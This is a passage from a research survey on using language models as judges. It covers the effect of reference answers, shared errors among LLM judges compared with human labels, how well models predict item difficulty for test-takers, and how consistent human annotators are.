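One way to study subject knowledge is to give a judge the correct answer or withhold it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all of them, and experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the answers themselves. Since the experts had also marked the judges' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions a judge was able to answer from those it wasn't. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the experts when it judged one answer at a time:

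| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o did little better than chance when judging answers to questions it had itself got wrong. Consulting its own answer didn't help, because that answer was wrong. An expert's answer closed the gap between these questions and the ones it had got right, and narrowed it to varying degrees for the other four judges. With expert answers, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o could without them.

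Correctness matters most in a reference answer. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with references that GPT-4o wrote and people verified. It fell to 0.21 with subtly wrong references, well below the 0.46 they reached with no reference. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for the 40 questions, they found 15 with a wrong result or invalid reasoning. An error in a reference is worse than an error by one judge, because every judge that follows the reference repeats it.

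The study used verdicts of correct or incorrect, so it doesn't show how far a missing reference moves a rating on a scale. The experts also had the reference answers when they marked, so some of the gain in agreement may come from judges and experts using the same answer key. The models are old, and current ones could answer more of these questions. But developers mostly want to evaluate new models on questions that are hard for those models, and a judge of similar ability lacks the same knowledge.

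A reference answer also has to override what the judge already believes. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers to factual questions with incorrect ones and asking thirteen judges whether each answer was correct according to the reference. With random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Many judges rejected answers that matched the reference in the prompt. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement agreed with what the judge believed, so the judges could follow the instruction but gave their own knowledge priority over the reference.

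An evaluator can have good reason to want a judge to follow a reference that contradicts the judge's beliefs, for instance when a fact has changed since the model's training or a course teaches its own definition. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't make judges follow such references reliably, and neither did model size alone. Newer models and those that reason before answering did much better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions, and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B scored 85.2%, while the ordinary version dropped to 49.3%.

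A judge that accepts the reference answer may still not know enough to recognise why a different argument fails. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded language models' attempts at the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it scored every attempt higher than the examining committee did. Their scores for style and language were broadly similar, but they differed on substance, where the committee found many legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o overlooked.

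*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives three judges from different developers the reference solution for each case and lets them credit departures from it only if they are legally sound. It also has the judges score three control answers per case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts. If a judge gives the wrong case's solution a decent grade, there is a problem with the grading. The final score is the median of the three judges' scores, which limits the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient judge but can't correct for all three being too harsh or too lenient.

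### Exams without the course

A university lecturer who marks an exam knows what the course covered. In *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024), lecturers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology graded seven language models' answers to ten computer science exams, and three models then graded the answers too. Including the lecturers' reference answers in the prompt raised the correlation with the lecturers' points on text-only questions from 0.61 to 0.70 for GPT-4V, from 0.45 to 0.60 for Llama 3 and from 0.23 to 0.31 for Mixtral. On questions with images, GPT-4V's correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.54, but there were only 33 of these.

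GPT-4V's grades tracked the lecturers' less well on easy questions (0.63) than on hard ones (0.73). Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, found the same pattern when three Llama models graded SciEx answers without reference answers or course material. They suggest that the models lacked course knowledge. A question may be easy for students because the lecture covered it, but a model without the course material can't tell what the lecturer expects.

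That explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by giving a judge the lecture notes. In the original study, Mixtral and Llama 3 graded easy questions better than hard ones, which the explanation doesn't predict. The correlation could also be lower on easy questions because their answers earn similar points, leaving little variation to track.

Sandan and colleagues tried to help the judges by showing them other answers. In their knockout tournament, the judge sees two answers to the same question and gives points to both. The answer with more points advances, and each answer's final score is the average of the points it received. The correlation between the judges' and lecturers' points on individual questions rose for all three models, from 0.37 to 0.56 for the middle-sized one and from 0.62 to 0.65 for the largest. The judges also improved markedly on easy questions.

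Seeing other answers could partly make up for not knowing the reference population, because they show the judge what answers to this question tend to look like. But the tournament also averages several scores for many answers, which would reduce scatter even if the comparisons gave the judge no useful information. The extra answers can also make ratings worse. When the largest model rated translations, its correlation with human scores dropped from 0.40 to 0.27. Sandan and colleagues suspect that the model could already do this simpler task, so the other translations only added noise.

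### Nine panels with identical criteria

If LLM judges fill gaps in their knowledge in the same way, they should agree with one another more than with people who have that knowledge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found this pattern in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, although they designed the study to test whether a cheap classifier can replace an LLM judge. They compared two *decision models* (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three fast, low-priced language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). A decision model returns a probability for each permitted level and writes no explanation.

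All the judges received the same 5,003 items, each a text and one criterion, with the same criterion wording and no anchor examples. The items came from seven public benchmarks with human labels, which the researchers divided into nine panels. Two panels, on chemistry answers and health advice, had only yes-or-no criteria. The other seven mainly used ordinal scales. For these seven, the table gives the average quadratic-weighted kappa among Jev and the three LLM judges, and their average kappa with the human labels.

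| Panel | What the annotators rated | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Essays by learners of English | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| FED-Turn | Single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| FED-Dialogue | Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| HelpSteer2 | Replies by AI assistants | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| USR-TC | Replies in conversations about facts | 0.65 | 0.53 |
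| USR-PC | Replies in conversations between personas | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The judges agreed with one another more than with the labels on all seven panels, even when the Decider replaced Jev. This alone doesn't prove that the judges shared a mistake, because noisy labels would also lower their agreement with the labels. People disagreed a good deal too. One annotator could be compared with the others on six panels, and the judges' average agreement with the labels was lower than the annotators' own on only two of them, ELLIPSE and USR-PC.

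Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels, 84 in all, and checked how the three LLM judges had rated the same items. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The researchers estimated that independent errors would have produced 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong level to other items with the same criterion and human label. This baseline therefore accounts for a general tendency to rate low. The share of repeats stayed between 94.8% and 97.2% when the judges read whole rubrics at once, reasoned at higher effort, or were replaced with more expensive models from the same companies. For the Decider's most confident errors, the share was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

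Some of these apparent errors may have been defensible ratings. On the panels with several annotators, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the annotators disagreed. Disagreement can't explain the repeated errors on items where the annotators were unanimous, but the sample had only ten of those.

The judges' shared offset from the human labels is clearest on ELLIPSE. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. Their averaged labels put 36.3% of the items at levels 4 and 5, while the five judges in Jev's group (the three LLM judges and two ways of querying Jev) each put at most 4.2% there. Rounding explains part of the difference, because a pair of ratings such as 3 and 4 counts as a 4. But 25.4% of the raters' individual scores were also 4 or 5.

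In its main setting, Jev matched the label on only 13.4% of the items, while one human rater matched the other on 51.4%. Jev placed nearly all the essays too low on the scale, but its ordering of them followed the raters' average about as closely as one rater's ordering followed the other's. When the researchers raised each of Jev's ratings by one level, it matched 50.4% of the labels. The judges also compressed the scale and fell furthest short on the best essays, so a constant shift doesn't quite account for all of the error.

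### What the human raters may have known

In an appendix, Rao and Callison-Burch propose that the annotators followed conventions missing from the criterion texts. On ELLIPSE, the missing information may be the reference population. The human raters had trained to score essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The judges read the corpus's level descriptions but didn't have that training. The grammar descriptions differ only in words of quantity. For example, errors occur "throughout" at level 1, and there are "many" at level 2 and "some" at level 3. Gemini found errors in nearly every clause of one essay and chose level 1. The other four judges also chose level 1, but both human raters chose level 2. Someone who has read hundreds of such essays knows how many errors are normal, and the rubric doesn't include that number.

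The judges did much better on cohesion, where the descriptions mention things a reader can find in the text, such as transitional phrases. They matched between 36% and 45% of the cohesion labels, close to the human raters' 45%. On grammar they matched between 0.4% and 19%, while the human raters matched 50%. The traits differ in other ways too, so the descriptions may not explain the whole gap. Even on cohesion, the judges rated the essays about half a level too low.

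The two USR panels offer another comparison because they define an engaging reply in exactly the same words. In the conversations between personas, annotators gave the top level in 59.4% of their ratings, and Jev and the LLM judges rated the replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low. In the conversations about facts, annotators gave the top level in only 34.7% of their ratings, and the judges were at most 0.31 levels too low. The annotators may have judged each reply against the others in its collection. A simpler possibility is that the replies in the second collection fit the wording of the top level better, since it mentions presenting "an interesting fact" and that collection gives speakers facts to talk about.

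Other conventions look more like unwritten rules that the annotators added to the rubric. One USR criterion is whether a reply makes good use of a fact that the speaker received. For 18 of the sampled replies, there was no fact to use. The annotators marked the criterion as met for all 18, while Jev marked it as unmet for 16. Either rule would work, but a judge can't tell from the text which one the annotators adopted.

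Annotators sometimes rate in ways that contradict the rubric's wording. In LFQA, the top level for factual accuracy requires an answer to be "entirely accurate", yet two of three annotators gave this level to an answer falsely stating that an SD card needs no power supply. All five judges chose "partially accurate". The annotators, who were crowd workers, may well have been the ones who lacked the relevant knowledge. Teaching the judges to copy such ratings would make them agree more with the labels but make them worse at checking facts.

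Rao and Callison-Burch call their explanation exploratory. They derived the candidate conventions from the judges' errors, so the conventions would be expected to fit those errors. They compared the judges' text with the annotators' instructions only for ELLIPSE, and the instructions for the other panels might state some of the supposedly unwritten conventions. The judges may also have learned similar priors in training, applied the criteria too literally or avoided the top levels. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities. Random noise in the labels doesn't explain the ELLIPSE results well, however, because it would produce errors in both directions, and 99.5% of Jev's errors there were underestimates.

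The Decider's result is harder to explain. It read the same ELLIPSE descriptions, with no anchor essays, and matched 51.0% of the labels in one of its two settings, compared with 51.4% for the human raters. Its published list of training data includes the HelpSteer2 labels but doesn't name ELLIPSE. So a model can come close to the trained raters from the descriptions alone. Its training may have happened to give it a suitable standard for learner essays, or the other judges' trouble with ELLIPSE may have little to do with missing knowledge.

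Rao and Callison-Burch describe experiments that could test the account. The most direct is to rerun ELLIPSE with sample essays for each level. They would also rewrite the grammar scale to name observable features and remove the phrase equating level 5 with "native-like facility", which may have led the judges to compare teenagers' essays with the writing of native speakers. Another test is to give the judges' text to people without rater training. If they rated the essays as low as the models did, missing conventions would be the likely cause. If they rated them as the trained raters did, the cause might be something the models share. Nobody has yet run these tests on the panels.

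### Putting knowledge into the rubric

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) presents MERG, a method meant to make LLM judges use subject knowledge before scoring. The judge first writes down information about the field, including its quality standards and common mistakes. It then lists biases that might affect its scoring, writes a rubric for the task and scores the answer under that rubric, citing evidence from the text. The judges were Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and they scored answers to 100 writing tasks.

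One task asked for an investment pitch for an education company in China. The answer promised rapid growth in after-school tutoring, although a 2021 policy had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren. With an ordinary rubric, Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. The scores were close because both models had overlooked the policy. MERG brought in the relevant knowledge, and the scores then varied widely. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 because of the policy and some inconsistent figures, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini stayed at 9.9, arguing that the pitch turned the policy into an advantage.

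MERG lowered the correlation between judges in all ten conditions that Song and colleagues compared. The average fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for answers by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for answers by Qwen3-235B. But the effect depended on the field. The correlation rose by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing, and fell by 0.06 for literature. Song and colleagues attribute this difference to professional standards. Judges who recall the conventions for citing sources tend to recall the same ones, but no accepted standard determines whether a Gothic horror story should put dread before psychological ambiguity.

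The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. Each field had only 12 to 19 tasks, so the small drop for literature could easily be due to chance. Much of the overall fall may come from judges writing different rubrics. When every judge wrote its own, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.25 for the two models' answers. They rose to 0.54 and 0.70 when the judges wrote their own criteria under five shared headings, such as content and style.

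MERG also draws only on knowledge the judge already has. It can bring up a law the judge would otherwise have overlooked, but it can't supply what a lecturer covered or how a group of trained raters treats borderline essays. Since Song and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with, the higher agreement in education could mean that the judges recalled the right professional standard, or that they all recalled the same wrong one.

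## Can language models rate how hard something is for people?

A question is hard for people with a certain background if many of them fail it or need a long time to answer it. A question about drug interactions may be easy for final-year medical students and nearly impossible for law students, so a difficulty rating only makes sense for a specified group.

An exam board can ask an expert to label a question easy, medium or hard, or it can give the question to several hundred people from the group the exam is for and count the correct answers. The expert's label is a prediction of that count. Counting is slow, and *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole process of reviewing newly tested questions can take months, so test developers would like language models to make the prediction. Agreement with an expert's labels shows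 only that a model rates questions as the expert does. Researchers have to compare the model's ratings with people's actual results to find out whether it can predict what people find hard.

### Estimating difficulty from answers

The share of people who answer correctly is the simplest measure, but it depends on who took the test. Item response theory separates the difficulty of the question from the ability of the people. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

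$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, both measured along the same line. This is Samejima's formula with a single threshold and $\alpha = 1$. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

Suppose question A has a difficulty of 0 and question B a difficulty of 1, and two groups of students have abilities of −1 and 1.

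| | Question A ($b = 0$) | Question B ($b = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker group ($\theta = -1$) | 27% correct | 12% correct |
| Stronger group ($\theta = 1$) | 73% correct | 50% correct |

In both groups, the odds of getting A right are about 2.7 times the odds of getting B right. B would still look easier if only the weaker group took A and only the stronger group took B, since 27% would get A right and 50% would get B right. Because the odds ratio is the same in both groups, test developers can put questions from different exams on one scale, as long as the exams share some test-takers or questions.

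*Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension* (Raina and Gales, 2024) uses English reading questions from Cambridge exams at four levels. Within a level, the share of correct answers put the questions in nearly the same order as the difficulty parameter, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Across all four levels, the correlation fell to 0.72 because people of different ability take the exams at each level.

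The parameter still depends on the population. If the weaker group had just studied the topic of question B, it might find B easier than A, and no single value of $b$ would describe both groups.

### How well models predict it

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, on four sets of exam questions with difficulty values from real test-takers. The sets were 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), 793 Cambridge reading questions, and two sets from the SAT, an American college admission test, with 1,338 reading and writing questions and 1,385 mathematics questions. Each model was given a question with its correct answer and predicted how difficult students would find the question.

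The average rank correlation between predicted and real difficulty was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 did best overall with 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached only 0.34. Most predictions fell in a narrow band towards the easy end, and they matched other models' predictions more closely than the students' results. Agreement between models was therefore weak evidence that they were right, as with the essay ratings by several LLM judges in the previous section. Li and colleagues don't report how well experienced teachers would have done on the same questions, so the low correlations don't show that models are worse at this than people.

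*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested ten models on 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. These models also rated questions too easy, most by about one point on a ten-point scale and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Predicting the average difficulty for every question would have given a smaller typical error than any model's, even with its best prompt. Much of the error came from rating questions too easy overall, but the models also ranked the questions poorly, with a best rank correlation of 0.37.

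Brant and colleagues also tested whether models adjust to the population. They gave four of the models prompts that differed only in which of seven countries they named. The ratings shifted a little, in ways that depended on the model and the subject. They conclude that models aren't ready to adapt difficulty to different groups of students. A model asked to rate difficulty for pupils in Brazil may therefore still rate it for some default student.

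### The curse of knowledge

People who know something often have trouble imagining not knowing it, which psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. Li and colleagues think the models have a similar problem. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can't use its own mistakes to judge which questions people will get wrong. Of the hardest third of the medical questions, judged by the students' results, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. For SAT mathematics the figure was 32.2%.

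The models' ratings were a poor guide even to which questions the models themselves got wrong. When a model answered one question wrongly and another correctly, it had rated the first as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-5, the figure was 67%.

An obvious remedy is to ask the model to play a weaker student, which Li and colleagues tried in two ways. When the models answered questions in that role, their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5's fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics, and GPT-4o's rose from 95.2% to 96.0% on the medical questions. When the models predicted difficulty in the role of a weak, average or strong student, any single role could make the predictions better or worse. Averaging the predictions over all the roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this gain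 to averaging out noise, since the models showed so little sign of imitating students successfully.

But their prompts barely described what a weak student is like, and role-play worked much better in Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Take Out Your Calculators*. The study used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. When asked directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly, the models gave estimates that barely correlated with the real percentages. The researchers then had each model answer every question as 300 different pupils, spread over the assessment's four skill levels, and counted the correct answers. The combined answers of three Gemma models had correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 with real results for the three grades. These three models had done best individually, so the figures may somewhat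 overstate how well the method works.

Difficulty was estimated by counting the simulated pupils' wrong answers, which requires a model that can make mistakes. Gemma 2 27B, which solved 74% of the questions when answering as itself, reached a correlation of 0.78 in grade 12, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% and simulated pupils relatively poorly. But weaker models don't always do better. Llama 3.1 8B solved 81% and its correlation stayed below 0.45 in every grade, whereas Gemma 3 27B solved 83% and stayed above 0.70. The simulated pupils' mistakes also differed somewhat from those of real pupils. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only 31 to 47% of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 20 to 25% for guessing.

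Newer models still underestimate how hard questions are for people. Wang and colleagues asked several models to sort 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions too easy and did very badly on the hard ones. The older GPT-4.1 did better, with a weighted kappa of 0.578 in its best setting. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model trained on questions with known difficulty levels, reached 0.625. Wang and colleagues warn against relying on models to write questions of a chosen difficulty if those models rate most questions as easy.

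### What the activations contain

A model may hold information about difficulty that it doesn't use when asked for a rating. As a model reads a problem, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, and researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts a property of the problem, such as its difficulty.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty. They sampled 500 problems from each set, tested probes at many places in each model using five-fold cross-validation, and reported the best result for each model. On problems from American mathematics competitions, with difficulty estimated from human results, the best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.88, and every model tested on this set reached at least 0.82. On school-level word problems,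 with difficulty estimated from language models' results, the best probe reached only 0.58.

These two sets contain different problems, which could explain the gap. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) removes that doubt by predicting both kinds of difficulty from the same activations. Probes predicted human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 and the model's own success rate with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. The probes also did better than predictions based on a problem's length or the words in it.

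Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty well but struggle to state it. Their experiments support the first claim, but they rely on earlier work for the second because they didn't ask their 60 models for ratings. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own answers in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probe got all three labels of a query right 94% of the time, compared with 68% for the model when prompted with four examples. But those labels described the capabilities a query requires, not how many people would fail it.

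A probe should also do better for the simpler reason that it has learned from hundreds of problems with known difficulty which features go with failure in that population, whereas a model that is only prompted for a rating has had no such training. ConvBERT had the same advantage over GPT-4.1.

A probe's usefulness also depends on its labels. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe on problems from DeepMath, which are annotated with difficulty levels. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about what annotators consider hard, which may differ from what solvers get wrong.

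### Rating one question or comparing two

Even a model with a good sense of which questions are harder may not know what level of difficulty counts as "7 out of 10" for a given group of students. If that is the main problem, asking the model which of two questions is harder should work better than asking it for a rating.

Comparing questions worked better than rating them when Raina and Gales tried both methods in 2024 with ChatGPT-3.5 on 658 Cambridge reading questions. For the ratings, the model scored each question from 1 to 10, and they averaged 250 ratings per question. For the comparisons, it compared each question with 250 others, and the question's score was the number of times the model called it harder. The rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.183 for the ratings and 0.404 for the comparisons. Both methods used 250 judgments per question, so the comparisons' advantage did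 not come from averaging more judgments.

Two studies from October 2026 update this result. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tested six open-weight models on the 667 USMLE questions and on 528 questions from PANCE, the American licensing exam for physician assistants. Each model rated every question once, from 0 to 100, and compared it with at least 40 others, with every pair shown in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, each question in the pair got half a win. A Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into scores. The table gives the rank correlations with real difficulty on the larger part of each question set (466 and 370 questions).

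| Model | USMLE, ratings | USMLE, comparisons | PANCE, ratings | PANCE, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Comparisons did better than ratings in 11 of the 12 cases, but they also used far more judgments. On the USMLE, each model made about 27,000 comparisons and only 667 ratings. With only five comparisons per question, comparisons were still ahead in nine cases, and the small lead for Gemma 4 on PANCE disappeared. Most models got about 95% of the full benefit from 10 to 15 comparisons per question. More comparisons didn't help when a model judged difficulty poorly; Gemma 3 stayed at about 0.06 on PANCE however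 many it made.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the method. On held-out questions, a single rating per question from Claude Opus 5 gave correlations of 0.443 and 0.488. The best combinations of comparisons, simulated answers and simple features from open-weight models gave almost the same correlations, 0.447 and 0.494. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether comparisons would also improve Opus 5's results.

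*What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), by the same three researchers, looks more closely at the ratings, using 12 models and the 201 USMLE and 158 PANCE test questions. The prompt defined the scale by the share of examinees who answer correctly and stated that the questions were spread evenly over it, so the average rating should have been about 50. On the USMLE questions, Opus 5 averaged 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19, but they had the highest rank correlations, 0.443 and 0.394. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B averaged 55 and 53, but their correlations were only 0.13 and 0.16. Strong models seem to underestimate how hard the questions are for people but rank them more accurately, so they have a large offset and less scatter, in the terms used earlier. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on the medical questions in the 2025 study, where its correlation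 of 0.36 was the highest of the 21 models.

The researchers also tried to give the models the knowledge of the population they lacked. They showed Opus 5 the other questions with their real difficulty and had it write rubrics describing what makes questions hard on each exam. In its rubric for comparing PANCE questions, Opus 5 wrote that the judge should not treat a question as easy just because the fact it asks for seems elementary to a language model. With the rubrics for ratings, the models used more of the scale, and Opus 5's weighted kappa for five broad levels of difficulty rose from 0.196 to 0.326 on USMLE and from 0.162 to 0.245 on PANCE. But all five commercial models ordered the questions slightly or clearly worse on both exams.

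Seven open-weight models also compared 1,200 pairs from each exam. Gemma 4 was again the best, choosing the harder question about 63% of the time on both exams, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics for comparisons had mixed effects on accuracy and usually made verdicts depend more on which question came first. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a judge with several explicit criteria may weigh them differently when the order changes.

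### From questions to solutions

These studies measure the difficulty of questions, mostly multiple-choice ones, where researchers can count wrong answers, but there are no wrong answers to count for a solution. When people ask a judge how difficult a solution is, they could mean how hard it is to find, how hard it is to follow, or how much a reader must have studied first. The question's difficulty can't replace any of these measures, because one question can have very different solutions, like the two proofs about primes ending in 1.

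A judge that finds every step obvious may well rate a solution as easier to follow than students would find it, just as strong models underrate the difficulty of exam questions, though none of these studies tested this. Pairwise comparison would remove an offset of this kind, but the judge would still need to know who the reader is. A number theorist may prefer the one-line proof, while a pupil who has never heard of Dirichlet's theorem may need the longer one to be convinced.

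A rubric can also avoid making claims about people. A level such as "uses a concept from a graduate course" depends only on the text of the proof and a syllabus, so a model might assign it accurately even if it can't predict how many students would get stuck. The low correlations for exam questions don't count against such ratings unless a developer reports them as difficulty for students. To support that claim, someone would have to give the solutions to students and measure what they understood, for example by removing a step from each proof and counting how many students can fill it in.

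## How consistent are human annotators and LLM judges?

Developers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with human ones, so they need to know how well people agree with one another. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested judges on the same rated news summaries as Choi and colleagues. The ratings come from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which covers 100 articles, each summarized by 16 models. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Each expert had written conference papers or a thesis on summarization.

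Krippendorff's alpha was 0.492 for the crowd workers and only 0.413 for the experts. After a second round, the experts' alpha was 0.713.

### How the experts came to agree

In the second round, the experts rechecked only the summary scores on which they had differed most. If one expert's score was more than two points from a colleague's and the other two scores were within a point of each other, that expert had to recheck it. If the gap was that large but there was no clear outlier, all three rechecked their scores. They could see one another's first scores while doing this.

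Suppose the three scores were 1, 4 and 5. The squared gaps between them are 9, 16 and 1, which add up to 26. If the first expert reconsiders and changes the 1 to a 3, the sum falls to 6. Alpha depends on squared gaps, so a few revisions of this kind can raise it a lot.

The second round was meant to correct mistakes, and some revisions will have done so. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the other scores could also move experts' ratings towards the average, and they encouraged the experts to stay critical. The revised ratings may well be better labels, but 0.713 measures agreement after the experts had seen each other's scores. Agreement among three new experts working alone would probably be closer to 0.413.

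Other projects have raised agreement in similar ways. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three raters of product review summaries discussed every score on which any two differed by two or more points until all three were within one point, which guaranteed high agreement. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between rounds, and the paper attributes the improvement on relevance to fuller guidelines. But *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, reports that high agreement on relevance was still hard to reach after a few rounds of feedback.

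The experts in SummEval also disagreed with the crowd workers, and the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. One summary was factually correct but repeated words and phrases. The experts gave it 5.0 for factual consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The crowd workers' scores tended to be similar on all four criteria, perhaps because of a halo effect. Their alpha was still higher than the experts' first-round alpha, so the group that agreed more may have paid less attention to the criteria.

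### Carelessness, severity and taste

Two annotators can disagree for several reasons, and a simple model separates them:

$$Y_{ijt} = q_i + s_j + v_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the rating that annotator $j$ gives answer $i$ on occasion $t$, and $q_i$ is the answer's quality. The offset $s_j$ is how lenient or severe the annotator is in general. The term $v_{ij}$ is the annotator's lasting opinion of this particular answer, which may come from taste or from expertise that others lack. The last term, $e_{ijt}$, is whatever would change if the annotator rated the answer again. It includes careless slips, as well as the variation that arises when a careful annotator finds two levels defensible and sometimes picks one, sometimes the other. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call these three sources of disagreement level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise.

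If all annotators rate the same answers, their average ratings show which annotators rate more harshly. Separating differences in taste from carelessness requires asking the same annotator to rate the same answer twice, which few projects do.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, applied this way of thinking to HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbot replies about health. In their data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a reply met a criterion. The verdicts were yes or no, and nearly every case had exactly two physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. The researchers divided the variance of the verdicts into three parts:

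| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The physicians' share of the variation is small, so they differed little in severity. The criterion's share arises mostly because replies meet some criteria more often than others. The criterion being applied explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as pattern noise and occasion noise, but it must also include real differences between good and bad replies, because their model has no term for the quality of the individual reply. As a rough correction, if two physicians disagree 22% of the time, the variance within a case is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, so disagreement makes up about three fifths of the variance. Severity accounts for only about 4% of that disagreement.

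Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so a few bad annotators were not responsible either. Missing information mattered more. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Annotators disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% when only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question. However, the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

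The rest could be differences of opinion or momentary error. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who re-examined the same breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time. If the HealthBench physicians were similarly inconsistent, momentary error would account for a good part of their disagreement with each other.

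### The ceiling on a judge's correlation

Noisy human ratings also limit how well an LLM judge can appear to do. Suppose a rating is the sum of a true score and a random error, where the true score is the average that a very large number of similar annotators would give. The reliability $R$ is the share of the ratings' variance that comes from true scores. A perfect judge, which always returns the true score, then has a correlation of $\sqrt{R}$ with the ratings. If the judge is noisy too, the observed correlation is

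$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{judge}}\,R_{\text{human}}}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that would remain if neither side had any random error.

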